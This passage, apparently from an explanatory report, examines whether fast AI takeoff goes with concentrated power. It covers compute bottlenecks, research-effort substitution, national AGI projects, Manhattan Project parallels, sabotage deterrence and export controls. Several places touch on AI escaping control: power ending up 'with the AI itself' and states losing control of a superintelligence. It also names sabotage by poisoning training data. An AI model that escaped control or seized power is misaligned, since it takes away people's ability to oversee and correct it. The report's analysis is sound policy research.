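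The figures for growth are equally rough. Davidson and colleagues assume that the first AI to match top human experts will need 100,000 times as much computation to train as a human brain uses to learn. Closing that gap and then improving on the brain ten-millionfold gives the trillionfold growth in the first row. Past jumps between AI generations, such as GPT-3 to GPT-4, took roughly a thousandfold increase in effective compute, so software alone might provide four more such jumps. Progress can also accelerate for longer when there is more room for growth.

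### How the bottleneck affects power

A software explosion needs only chips and algorithms that already exist, so the developer with the most chips and the best algorithms has the advantage. Davidson and colleagues think it would most likely happen in the United States. They add that one country or even one company could end up in control if the explosion is large enough for the leader to pull far ahead.

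If progress also needs better chips, the leader depends on the companies that design and make them, many of which are in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. If it needs more factories too, mining, construction and energy companies also gain influence. Davidson and colleagues expect countries that can expand their industry quickly, such as China and Saudi Arabia, to play a larger part in a full-stack explosion.

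The bottleneck therefore passes the direction test. Takeoff is fast and power is concentrated if better software is enough, but takeoff is slow and power is spread out if progress has to wait for factories. The bottleneck also affects speed and concentration separately, as a common cause must, because delays in the loop influence speed and ownership of the necessary inputs influences concentration.

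The delays also affect power, because they determine how much a lead matters. If one developer is four months ahead, its lead is longer than one round of the software loop, so it could train a better AI researcher before its nearest rival matches its current one. But if the next step requires a factory that takes three years to build, the same lead is only a ninth of a round.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) explains how a lead could become decisive. States, companies and branches of government can restrain one another only while none is vastly more capable than the rest. An intelligence explosion could remove that restraint, for example by turning a state's modest lead in cyber operations into an overwhelming one. Chan and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, also point out that the spread of the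 technology could preserve some of these checks.

Whether a factory bottleneck spreads power depends on who owns the factories. Today's chip industry spans many countries, but if one state owned the mines, power stations and chip factories, the bottleneck would lead to a slow takeoff with power concentrated in that state. Openness can have the opposite effect, producing a fast takeoff with shared power, if it lets several developers with similar chips start a software explosion together.

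The bottleneck does less well at screening off speed from concentration. Even among software explosions, larger ones are likely to be faster and to concentrate power more, since a small one may end before the leader has pulled far ahead. Speed and concentration would then still vary together with the bottleneck held fixed. The strength of the feedback loop and the room for growth would explain some of the remaining correlation.

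### A slow start can have a fast finish

The direction test is harder to apply when the pace changes during takeoff. In what Davidson and colleagues call the gradual scenario, neither software nor chip design is enough to cause an explosion, and a full-stack explosion begins at about the pace of AI progress between 2020 and 2024. It keeps accelerating until AI progress has a doubling time of months or less. In theory, effective compute might eventually double every day or so, about a hundred times as fast as in recent years. If ownership of the industry were spread over many countries, power would still be divided when growth became extremely fast.

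This takeoff is still slow in clock time, because significantly superhuman AI comes only after long delays and a large industrial expansion. The bottleneck therefore passes the direction test. It would fail only if speed meant the highest growth rate that AI eventually reaches.

Power might not stay divided during the fast finish either. Suppose two countries start with equal industries, and one doubles its industry every five months and the other every six. After five years, the first has four times as much industry as the second. Davidson and colleagues suggest that authoritarian countries might grow faster because they could save and invest more of their income.

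In the bumpy scenario, a software explosion increases effective compute about a thousandfold and then stalls until better chips and more factories arrive. The leader would be roughly one GPT-sized jump ahead for a while. If it used that time to gain control of important suppliers, power could remain concentrated through the slower stages that follow.

In the rapid scenario, software improves at least a millionfold within months, and the resulting AI greatly shortens the delays in making chips and building factories, so the later stages also begin quickly. A full-stack explosion is therefore slower than a software explosion only if no software explosion comes first. Even so, Davidson and colleagues consider a takeoff of minutes, hours or days very unlikely, because computing power is limited and training a model takes months.

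### What has driven the best models so far?

Until early 2025, progress at the frontier came mainly from more computing power. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) studied 809 language models from October 2022 to March 2025. They used regression, a statistical method, to separate the effects of several influences on each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning.

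The regression estimates how a model's score depends on its training compute, the period in which it came out, and the company that made it. At equal compute, differences between periods measure the progress that all developers share, and differences between companies measure what some companies do better than others, which Mertens and colleagues call "secret sauce". The remaining variation is particular to the individual model.

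Ten times as much compute multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2, which would raise a score of 50 per cent to about 69 per cent. After a correction for lucky guesses, the best score in the data rose from 30 per cent for Llama 2 70B to 85 per cent for GPT-4.5. Training compute grew almost 5,000-fold between these two models, while shared progress made training only 7.5 times as efficient over the whole period.

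Mertens and colleagues conclude that compute explains 80 to 90 per cent of the performance of the best models. Across models in general, differences between companies explain 14 to 18 per cent of the variation in performance, and up to 34 per cent in some smaller samples. The most efficient company got about 60 times as much out of its compute as small developers. But efficiency also varied about 40-fold among models from the same company, so even the best developers could not reliably repeat their successes.

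Better methods made much more difference below the frontier. Among the major developers, the compute needed for a modest score of 15 per cent fell 50-fold. But Mertens and colleagues think no company or country is likely to stay in the lead at the frontier without superior access to compute.

These results come from data that end in March 2025, and the main analysis excludes reasoning models, which use extra compute to work through a problem before answering. When Mertens and colleagues added ten of these models, frontier progress appeared to depend somewhat less on scale, though scale remained the largest influence. The analysis relies mainly on one test, but a mathematics test gave similar results. The compute figures for large closed models are outside estimates, but the broad pattern held when the researchers left them out.

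The finding also complicates the link between scarce chips and shared power, because scarcity favours companies that already have plenty of chips. Davidson and colleagues expect chipmakers to gain influence because the leading companies need their next products. But this spreads power only if chipmakers can refuse to sell or can demand something in return. Otherwise, a chip bottleneck could produce a slow takeoff with power in few hands, contrary to the pairing of slow takeoff with shared power.

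### Can research effort replace computing power?

Software researchers need computing power to test their ideas. If AI supplied a hundred times as much research effort but the number of chips stayed the same, progress would depend on how well the extra effort could replace computing power for experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. When it is above 1, one input can largely replace the other, but when it is below 1, extra effort soon achieves little without more computing power.

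The table shows what a hundredfold increase in research effort would do if compute stayed fixed and both inputs mattered equally at the start.

| Elasticity of substitution | Growth in research output |
|---|---|
| 2 | About 30-fold |
| 1 | 10-fold |
| 0.5 | Just under 2-fold |
| 0 | None |

For an elasticity of 2, the formula is

output = (½ × √compute + ½ × √effort)²

With compute at 1 and effort at 100, this gives (0.5 + 5)², or about 30. For an elasticity of 0.5, the formula is

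output = 2 ÷ (1/compute + 1/effort)

The result cannot rise above 2 however much effort AI supplies, because the term for compute stays at 1.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity from the choices OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024, when compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. A larger increase in compute per researcher in response to that change implies that the two can replace each other more easily. Their estimate was 2.58, which would make a software explosion plausible.

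The answer reversed when Whitfill and Wu counted experiments close to the size of the best models instead of total compute. If a laboratory gets ten times as much compute but its best model also needs ten times as much, it can still run only the same number of full-sized experiments. Measured this way, the elasticity was about zero, so extra effort would be almost useless without more experiments. A software explosion would then require ideas to become easier to find as AI improves, even with the same number of human researchers, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

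The elasticity was estimated from only 27 yearly observations, on the assumption that every laboratory always used a third as much compute for research as for training. Yet *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10 per cent to final training runs. A constant error in the ratio wouldn't affect the estimated elasticity, but a ratio that changed over the years could distort it badly, especially in the version that counts experiments.

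Newer work has not settled the question. Cunningham and colleagues call the evidence inconclusive and suggest that laboratories give teams random amounts of staff and compute to measure directly how each affects progress. A cheaper alternative is to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Chan and colleagues describe the evidence as mixed. Researchers can already predict some results of large training runs from very small ones, and better AI might extend this to more kinds of experiment. AI can also save compute by choosing experiments well, and in some situations it is already better than human experts at predicting which ideas will work.

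Even if the inputs are hard to substitute for each other, a software explosion could run for some time before it stalled. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes Epoch AI's argument that the acceleration would last until compute became the bottleneck, and that how far it got would depend on the elasticity of substitution. Spare chips from a hardware overhang would delay the bottleneck.

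### Do better algorithms need bigger computers?

A software explosion with a fixed number of chips would also be weaker if past improvements in algorithms depended on growing compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by removing modern improvements from a small Transformer and measuring how much more compute it then needed for the same result. The improvements they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain in training efficiency at this small scale, while an earlier estimate had put the total gain between 2012 and 2023 at about 22,000-fold.

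They then compared Transformers of different sizes with the LSTM, an older network design. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The Transformer's advantage therefore grew with compute. A better balance between model size and the amount of training data also mattered more at larger scales.

Together, these two changes account for 88 per cent of the gains, measured logarithmically, that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct at 2023 scale. This result agrees with Byrnes's view that most other improvements to learning algorithms have been modest. However, the largest Transformer in these experiments had only 29 million parameters, so the 2023 figure relies on a long extrapolation.

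If the extrapolation is right, some of the apparent progress in ideas came from growth in computing power. Software would then improve more slowly once the supply of chips stopped growing, and developers with the largest computers would benefit most from each discovery. A new design could still bring a large gain on existing chips, which is one way a paradigm change could loosen the limit that chips place on progress.

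### Which bottleneck holds now?

The best current evidence suggests that better software isn't yet enough to accelerate progress without more chips or researchers. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that for that to happen, each one-point rise on Epoch AI's index of general ability would have to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They roughly estimate that the actual gain per point has been about 9 per cent since the launch of coding agents, though it has recently been rising.

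Chan and colleagues also think that AI is probably approaching the threshold but has not reached it. Anthropic reported that AI completed 26 per cent of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1 per cent in March. If AI took over all such research and the returns stayed as high as some historical estimates suggest, progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. This calculation assumes that no other bottleneck, such as a shortage of compute for experiments, slows progress.

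Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that, with fixed numbers of chips and human researchers, a software explosion would require AI both to take over more kinds of research task and to need less compute to run. If AI could do only half of the tasks, even unlimited AI labour would raise research output at most about sixfold, because people would still have to do the rest. If AI could do almost all of the tasks but never became more efficient, the number of AI researchers would stay the same while new ideas became harder to find.

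Tadepalli calculates a return for each requirement, and each return must be above 1 for progress to accelerate. The central estimates are 3.45 for taking over tasks and 1.07 for efficiency (plausible range 0.45 to 2.52). Both returns were above 1 in 49 per cent of 200,000 simulations that drew the uncertain inputs at random, but Tadepalli warns that 49 per cent is not the probability of an explosion. The more robust result is that efficiency was the tighter limit in 80 per cent of the simulations.

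This model leaves out the compute used for experiments, so the real bottleneck could be tighter. It also doesn't account for AI possibly becoming much better than people at choosing research directions, which could make the bottleneck looser. Together with the results on frontier models, the evidence suggests that computing power is the main limit now but the software loop is getting stronger. Since the bottleneck can change during takeoff, today's chip shortage doesn't guarantee a slow and widely shared transition.

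An acceleration might also be short. Suppose that two parts of training each use 50 units of compute, and AI makes one of them a hundred times as efficient. The total falls from 100 units to 50.5, so overall efficiency slightly less than doubles, and further work on the same part can save at most another 0.5 units. Cunningham and colleagues expect short accelerations like this because AI will probably help with some parts of training much more than with others.

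They also distinguish the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that raise economic output. AI may improve quickly at optimising code, where it can easily check its own results, but more slowly at work that depends on scarce real-world data. A developer could then gain a long lead in AI research without a similar lead in running companies, building factories or conducting diplomacy.

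## Does state involvement explain it?

Governments can change who has the ideas, chips and factories that AI needs. They can merge laboratories, take over data centres, pay for new ones or destroy a rival's. State involvement could therefore explain why faster takeoff goes with more concentrated power, if it causes both.

But the effects of state involvement depend on its form. A state can combine AI development into one national project, support private companies with money and contracts, share a project with other states, or threaten to sabotage foreign projects. The table lists the most likely effects of each form. It includes two kinds of national project because a project's effects depend heavily on its purpose.

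| Form | Takeoff speed | Power | Fits the pairing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| National project that aims to win a race | Probably faster, if pooling outweighs delays | More concentrated | Yes |
| National project that puts caution first | Slower | More concentrated | No |
| Public money and contracts | Slightly faster | More spread out | No |
| Joint international project | Slower, if no rival stays outside | One project, many states | Depends on the unit |
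| Mutual threats of sabotage | Slower | More spread out | Yes |

### One national project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known forecast of a national project in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness. He expects the US government to have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. In his scenario, the leading laboratories merge more or less voluntarily, Congress spends trillions of dollars on chips and power, and a few hundred researchers move to a secure site. The companies might stay private and work under government contract, as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do when they build military aircraft.

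American law may already allow much of this. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to accept defence contracts and control the distribution of essential supplies. If the government took most of the advanced chips for its own project, nobody else could train a leading model, even without a formal ban.

A national project could speed up research as openness does and concentrate power as secrecy does. If the ten laboratories in the earlier example merge and keep their discoveries inside the project, its researchers can use all 100 discoveries a month while outsiders can use none. Takeoff becomes faster and power more concentrated, so this kind of project passes the direction test that openness failed.

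Secrecy also slows research inside a project. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, a study of spies in the American atomic bomb programme, explains that security officers tried to stop scientists from understanding the programme as a whole. Aschenbrenner expects an AI project to need extreme vetting, constant monitoring and limits on researchers' freedom to leave. Some of the best people might refuse to work under those conditions.

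Pooling chips would help less than one might expect. In December 2025 the five leading American developers together had computing power equal to about 6.1 million H100 chips in use, 3.5 times as much as OpenAI alone. OpenAI had been quadrupling its computing power every year, and at that rate it would have matched that total alone in about 11 months. A government project that also took all the other chips held by the five largest American owners would have had about eight times OpenAI's computing power, which OpenAI would have reached in a year and a half at the same rate. A merger provides this boost only once, but the boost would be valuable if a shortage of computing power for experiments were holding back research.

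Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) lists several effects that could cancel the boost. A single project would probably be more bureaucratic and would lose some of the innovation that comes from competition. China might try to slow it down, for example by blockading Taiwan, which makes many of the world's chips. China might also centralise its own AI development, perhaps more efficiently than the US. Forethought therefore finds it unclear whether a merger would speed up American progress or lengthen the country's lead.

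The effect on power is much clearer. A single project has more resources than any of the companies it replaces, and no competitors with the expertise to expose its misconduct. It also has less reason to sell its best AI to the public, because nobody else in the West can offer anything similar. It would work more closely with the government than several projects could, since there is only one president. Good rules could reduce these effects, for example by letting many companies adapt the project's models and sell access to them. But Forethought warns that a government could abandon such rules more easily than a company can escape its competitors.

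Even then, a national project may produce a single winner only within the West. If China responds with its own project and keeps up, power is more concentrated within each country but still divided between the two.

A large lead also makes it easier to slow down. Forethought describes a project that pools chips to pull ahead of China, then uses the extra time to pause when its AI reaches human level. This would speed up development before takeoff but slow takeoff itself. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to be able to use some of its lead for safety, perhaps by delaying a training run for three months. A project with this purpose would concentrate power during a slow takeoff, so state involvement could lead to concentrated power with either a fast or a slow takeoff.

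Aschenbrenner considers a government project inevitable, but Forethought disagrees. Rising costs will reduce the number of developers, but not necessarily to one. If advanced AI earned $300 billion and cost $100 billion to develop, two projects could split the revenue and both make a profit. Governments could also protect national security through contracts and partnerships. They could limit a leader's advantage by requiring it to sell rivals the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one.

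### Contracts, subsidies and shares

Governments mostly took this looser approach in 2025 and 2026. Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, reports that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all signed agreements with the US Department of Defense by 2025. In December 2025, the department launched GenAI.mil, a platform that gives its 3 million staff access to models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Buying from several companies gives each of them income and keeps the government from depending on a single supplier.

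The relationship became less friendly in early 2026, when Anthropic and the US government publicly disputed how the government could use Anthropic's models. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, warned that he could invoke the Defense Production Act. The government also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which could bar federal agencies and their contractors from working with the company. A state can therefore put great pressure on a developer without owning it. If it crippled a leading company this way, it would leave fewer competitors and slow some frontier AI development.

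A few months later, in June, President Trump said that the federal government might take stakes in leading AI companies, and named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (Tech Times, 2026). In July, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (Moon, 2026) described a Financial Times report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had suggested a 5 per cent stake in each leading company. *OpenAI's 5% stake pitch pulls AI deeper into Washington* (Wang, 2026) reported that OpenAI hoped to ease political pressure over the risks of its models and the distribution of profits. The idea was still under discussion on 1 November (Kyrylenko, 2026, *AI Bubble Fears Spark Bailout Debate As Trump Eyes Government Stakes*).

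A 5 per cent stake would give the government a share of the profits but little control, and the companies would still compete. None of these measures amounts to the merger that Aschenbrenner forecast, though the period he named has just begun.

Chatham House expects public money to spread power among countries. Governments that fear dependence on American or Chinese technology may pay more for a good-enough domestic product, which gives weaker companies a market. Europe's defence spending has nearly doubled in a decade, to about €381 billion in 2025, and a growing share goes to new technology. Japan subsidises domestic cloud computing, and India has a fund for military technology. Ukraine has become a leader in AI-guided drones because its army can test them in battle.

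This argument has limited force for takeoff. Chatham House's analysis covers only about the next year and deliberately excludes AGI. A country can have a good drone industry without being near the frontier of general AI. Public contracts are also small compared with what the leading developers spend. The US Department of Defense signed contracts worth an estimated $53 billion with big technology companies between 2018 and 2022, about as much as OpenAI alone planned to spend on computing in 2026. Such contracts probably speed up frontier progress only slightly, and they do more to help other countries adopt AI than overtake the leaders.

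China combines state direction with several competing companies. Under its policy of "civil–military fusion", the state expects private companies to help modernise the army and make the country technologically independent. It supports the most promising companies and acts as an early customer. The Chinese army is using models from DeepSeek, a commercial developer, in experiments with autonomous drones. The state is also funding a project to build a Chinese version of the Dutch machines that print the most advanced chips. If the project succeeds, two countries will be better able to sustain a long takeoff without each other's help.

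### The Manhattan Project as a test case

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is the usual model for a national AI project, but it began slowly. In 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that a bomb might be possible, and the government set up a committee. The physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for a $6,000 research grant. In 1941 the committee ignored a British report on the bomb for months, and the United States launched a full-scale effort only in December.

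The first test followed in July 1945, just over three and a half years later. At its peak the project cost about 0.4 per cent of American economic output, equivalent to around $80 billion a year in 2020. Levin and Maas (2020), in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, explain that this money could buy such rapid progress because by 1942 physicists understood the problem well enough to divide it into parts. Different teams could then work simultaneously on tasks such as enriching uranium and shaping the explosives.

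The same money would have achieved much less ten years earlier. Levin and Maas imagine the US government spending 4 or even 40 per cent of national output on military nuclear physics in 1932. They think it would probably still not have had a bomb by 1935, because the basic science was missing and nobody would have known how to spend the money. They call the later stage, when only a large engineering effort remains, a "runway". A state can greatly speed up a technology at that stage, but before then it has to wait for ideas.

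The American monopoly lasted four years, until the Soviet Union tested its first bomb, a copy of the American plutonium bomb, on 29 August 1949. Two separate spies had given Soviet intelligence the design, which reassured Soviet scientists who feared execution if the test failed. Spies made up less than 0.1 per cent of the project's employees but handed over about 10,000 pages of technical material.

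*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* compares two historians' estimates of how much espionage helped the Soviet bomb project. David Holloway thought that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without spies. If he is right, espionage shortened the American lead from six or seven years to four. Michael Gordin doubts that it saved any time, because Soviet scientists laboriously checked everything they received, but he agrees that it spared them much uncertainty.

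The spies also helped the Soviet Union get around a shortage of high-quality uranium ore. The United States and Britain had bought up most of the world's supply, so separating enough uranium for the simplest kind of bomb would have been slow and expensive. But low-quality ore was good enough for making plutonium, and the stolen design showed how to turn plutonium into a bomb. Because the design leaked, controlling the high-quality ore did less to protect the lead.

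The US government itself gave away some of the rest. Five days after the bombing of Hiroshima, it published the Smyth Report, an official account of the project, and Soviet engineers used the report as a general guide. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, had worried more about Congress discovering its budget than about Soviet spies. The FBI and army intelligence, which were rivals, shared the job of catching those spies.

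The Manhattan Project made the bomb arrive sooner and put it in the hands of one state, so it supports the idea that state involvement can cause both speed and concentration. The United States' four-year monopoly was very valuable, but it fell far short of a decisive strategic advantage. It did affect Soviet decisions. Stalin refused to support a North Korean invasion of the South in 1948 because he feared American intervention, but agreed in 1950, partly because he now had a bomb.

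### Where the comparison with AI fails

The biggest difference from the Manhattan Project is that private companies already spend heavily on AI. In 1940 the US government could multiply a tiny research budget thousands of times. Levin and Maas, writing in 2020, imagined that a state would increase spending on AGI by a factor of 10 to 100, to a level that private companies could not afford. At that time, no AI laboratory had a budget of even several billion dollars a year. OpenAI plans to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, more than half of Levin and Maas's $80 billion estimate for a modern Manhattan Project. To spend ten times as much as OpenAI, the US government would have to devote several times the Manhattan Project's share of the economy to AI.

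This also changes their assessment of whether AI had reached the runway. They thought it had not, partly because rich technology companies would surely invest far more if anyone could make a convincing case that AGI was close. The companies have since invested far more, which suggests they believe the remaining work is mostly engineering. But if the companies are right, private money has already bought much of the acceleration that a government could have provided.

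Levin and Maas also describe a future with no runway, in which computers and software keep improving and then a single discovery suddenly makes AGI possible on existing machines. Large budgets would be of little use, because nobody would know what to spend them on until the problem was solved. This closely resembles the missing-gear account of paradigm change, and it could end in a fast, unipolar takeoff without any state project. If Byrnes is right that a small group with a few chips can build superintelligence, a state could still fund that group but would have no special advantage in finding it.

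Espionage could shorten an AI lead more than it shortened the US nuclear lead. Soviet scientists had to build reactors and factories before they could use a stolen design, but a thief who copies a model's weights has the finished product and needs only chips to run it. Aschenbrenner therefore thinks only a government can protect superintelligence, while Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, doubt that even a government can.

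If progress comes mainly from scale, stealing ideas would matter less because, as *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* points out, no single algorithm would be as valuable as the plutonium bomb design. Spies could still steal practical details about training data or engineering, but they would find it harder to copy a researcher's sense of which experiments are worth trying, which may be one of the leading laboratories' main advantages.

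AI also improves by degrees, unlike a bomb, which either works or doesn't, so states with slightly weaker AI still have most of its military and economic benefits. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) warns more generally that nuclear analogies are leading AI policy in the wrong direction.

### A project shared by many states

Governments could also develop AGI together. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* includes a draft treaty. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, whose work on deterrence appears below, compare the idea to the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy. They observe that policymakers have shown less interest in an international project than in a national one.

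An international project could slow takeoff or speed it up. If every major power joined, the project would have nobody to race against and could choose a slow takeoff. If China or the United States stayed outside, the members would still have a reason to hurry. Pooling the world's chips and researchers could also make progress very fast, unless the treaty limited it.

A joint project run by many states would be unipolar if we count projects, and perhaps if we count dominant AI systems, but multipolar if we count the states that share control. Bostrom's singleton could take this form. Whether the project spread power in practice would depend on who could overrule whom, and on whether one member could take the model and leave.

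Forethought's *AGI and World Government* suggests that takeoff speed could determine how much power the first project to build AGI gains. After a large enough intelligence explosion, that project could become a world government in practice, even if nobody had planned it. But if bottlenecks slow progress, the same project's competitors may soon catch up and existing governments may cope.

Distrust is another obstacle to sharing power by agreement. The discovery in 1946 that the physicist Alan Nunn May had spied for the Soviet Union may have made international control of nuclear weapons less likely. AI espionage could likewise make an agreement to share power less likely, even though it spreads power among rivals.

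### Deterrence by sabotage

States can also limit one another without cooperating. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They argue that states will disable a rival's superintelligence project before it is complete, because the rival may dominate everyone else if it controls the superintelligence and will endanger everyone if it loses control.

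States could start quietly, by bribing employees to tamper with training data or by hacking the software so that the finished model performs badly. Training runs often go wrong anyway, so such attacks would be hard to detect. If this failed, states could openly attack a data centre's cooling or power supply, and as a last resort they could use missiles. A buried data centre would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff, and it would take three to five times as long to build and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in total.

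If each side knows that the other can sabotage its AI projects, neither should try to gain a monopoly. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a stalemate that postpones superintelligence and keeps power divided. They think an American Manhattan Project for AI would undermine that stalemate, because satellites could easily spot the site and China would have strong reason to attack it.

Mutual vulnerability passes the direction test because takeoff is slow and multipolar when sabotage is easy, while one state can race ahead and win if sabotage is impossible. But the vulnerability has to be mutual. If the United States could disable Chinese data centres while protecting its own, sabotage would slow only China and help produce a single winner.

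Deterrence also works only if states can act in time:

time to notice + time to sabotage < time the rival needs to gain a decisive advantage

Suppose a state needs three months to notice a dangerous project and one month to disable it. It can stop a rival that needs a year to finish, but not one that needs ten weeks. Takeoff speed therefore affects whether deterrence is possible, and deterrence also affects takeoff speed. Projects using a new paradigm that needed only a few chips would be even harder to deter, because there would be no large data centre to watch or attack.

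Katzke and Futerman analyse the race that deterrence is supposed to prevent, assuming for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. Such an advantage requires an extremely rapid leap in AI's abilities, because if AI improved gradually, rivals could develop their own versions, copy the leader, or notice they were losing in time to intervene.

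A national project then faces a dilemma. If rivals can steal its work, they keep up and the race achieves little. If they cannot, they have a reason to attack before the project finishes. The project could avoid an attack if its rivals were unaware of what superintelligence could do, but then there would be no race to win. It could try to deceive them, but that is difficult with such large facilities. Rivals might also hold off if the race were so close that they still expected to win, but a race that close would leave no time for safety.

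Katzke and Futerman conclude that states should prefer mutual restraint, and they describe the choice states face as a trust dilemma. The table shows the paper's illustrative payoffs, with the American payoff first in each pair.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **United States races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each side does best if both hold back, but should race if it is sure the other will. If p is the probability that China holds back, restraint gives the United States an average payoff of 10p, while racing gives 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Restraint is better whenever p is above 1/9, so with these numbers even a little trust is enough, and inspections could provide it.

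The result depends on how dangerous governments believe a race to be. In another of their examples, the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States holds back. It considers the two outcomes equally disastrous, so it would go ahead. Hendrycks and colleagues expect this kind of reasoning to defeat any treaty not backed by the threat of force.

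### Four possible futures

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by researchers at the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compares four ways governments might respond to advanced AI. In the first, states build an "off switch", the technical and legal means to stop dangerous AI development everywhere, and eventually use it to halt progress for years or decades. In the second, a US national project races to superintelligence and tries to control AI worldwide. In the third, governments continue to regulate private companies lightly, and in the fourth, they rely on threats of sabotage.

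The table adds the likely speed and polarity of each future to the researchers' ratings of two of its risks. Polarity here counts states.

| Future | Takeoff speed | Polarity | Risk of war | Risk of lasting bad rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Slow | Multipolar | Low | Medium |
| US national project | Fast | Unipolar, if it succeeds | High | High |
| Light regulation | Fast | Multipolar | Medium | Medium |
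| Threat of sabotage | Slow | Multipolar | High | Medium |

Three of the four futures fit the pairing. Light regulation does not, because companies race one another while foreign states steal their models and others download open ones. A government that abandons light regulation could therefore move the world towards either end of the pairing. The researchers favour the off switch and consider the other three futures unacceptably dangerous.

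The national project's place in the table depends on it keeping its lead, surviving sabotage, controlling an intelligence explosion and turning better AI into power over other states. Sabotage also requires a narrow range of security, strong enough to keep AI from terrorists but weak enough for rival governments to see what is happening and interfere.

### Do states respond to speed?

In several of these accounts, governments react to AI progress rather than set its pace. Aschenbrenner compares AI with the Covid-19 pandemic, when American politicians ignored the danger for weeks and then shut down the country and spent more than 10 per cent of national output. He expects alarming advances in AI to have a similar effect. In his forecast, AI causes an intelligence explosion by automating AI research, and the government steps in because that explosion is approaching. The state mainly determines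 who controls superintelligence.

Levin and Maas expect governments' attitudes to change just as suddenly. While AGI seems distant, governments gain little from abandoning cooperation. Once they see a clear path to AGI, each has a strong reason to start a secret project, because the first country to build it might dominate the others. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* also predicts that light regulation will end as AI becomes important to military and economic power.

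State involvement would then be a step between speed and concentration, much like secrecy. Rapid progress would alarm governments, which would merge laboratories and leave power in fewer hands. This could partly explain why speed and concentration occur together, but state involvement would not be a common cause of both, because it does not explain why progress was rapid.

State involvement depends at first on how fast governments believe progress is. From 1983 to 1993, DARPA, the US military's research agency, spent about $100 million a year on the Strategic Computing Initiative, which aimed at what we would now call AGI. Levin and Maas think DARPA wrongly believed the technology was ready. The programme produced neither a takeoff nor a monopoly. State money had little effect on speed when the ideas were missing, as in the nuclear programme that Levin and Maas imagine for 1932.

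Governments may also react too slowly for the chain to work. More than two years passed between Einstein's letter and the full-scale bomb effort. With a similar delay, a government could still take over during a five-year takeoff, but Byrnes's takeoff of zero to two years would be over before its project began. Very fast takeoffs might leave power with a company or with the AI itself, while somewhat slower ones might give states time to seize it.

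## Does compute governance explain it?

A government that doesn't run its own AI project can still control the chips that other projects need. Compute governance is a set of rules on who may have these chips and how much computing power developers may use. Chips are easier to control than software, which is cheap and spreads freely. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that a few states, most of them American allies, dominate the chip supply chain, and that others cannot easily catch up because chip factories are expensive and complex.

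The four main instruments differ in whom they slow down.

| Instrument | Whom it slows | Takeoff at the frontier | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls on chips | Foreign followers | About as fast as before | More concentrated |
| Licences above a compute threshold | Developers of the largest models | Slower | Depends on who gets a licence |
| Cap on all developers | Everyone | Slower | Same ranking, with smaller gaps if copying continues |
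| Verified international halt | All the leading states | Slower, but possibly faster after the halt | Spread out while the halt lasts |

### Export controls widen the lead

Export controls require chipmakers to get a government licence before selling certain chips abroad. If the government refuses, foreign developers have fewer chips for research, while developers at home lose nothing.

The economist Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, assumes that the pace of research grows with the square root of the computing power behind it:

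relative pace = √(relative research compute)

Quadrupling research compute therefore doubles the pace, if the AI models helping with the research are equally good. A rival with a quarter of the leader's compute moves at half the leader's pace. If export controls cut the rival's compute to a sixteenth of the leader's, it moves at a quarter of the leader's pace. If the leader gains 24 points of ability in a year, the rival gains 12 without the controls and 6 with them, so the controls add 6 points to the gap.

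Copying makes compute cuts less effective at slowing a follower. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower that is six months behind and initially gets 81 per cent of its progress from copying the leader's discoveries. Cutting the follower's compute to a quarter would halve only the 19 per cent it produces itself, so its total pace would at first fall by less than a tenth.

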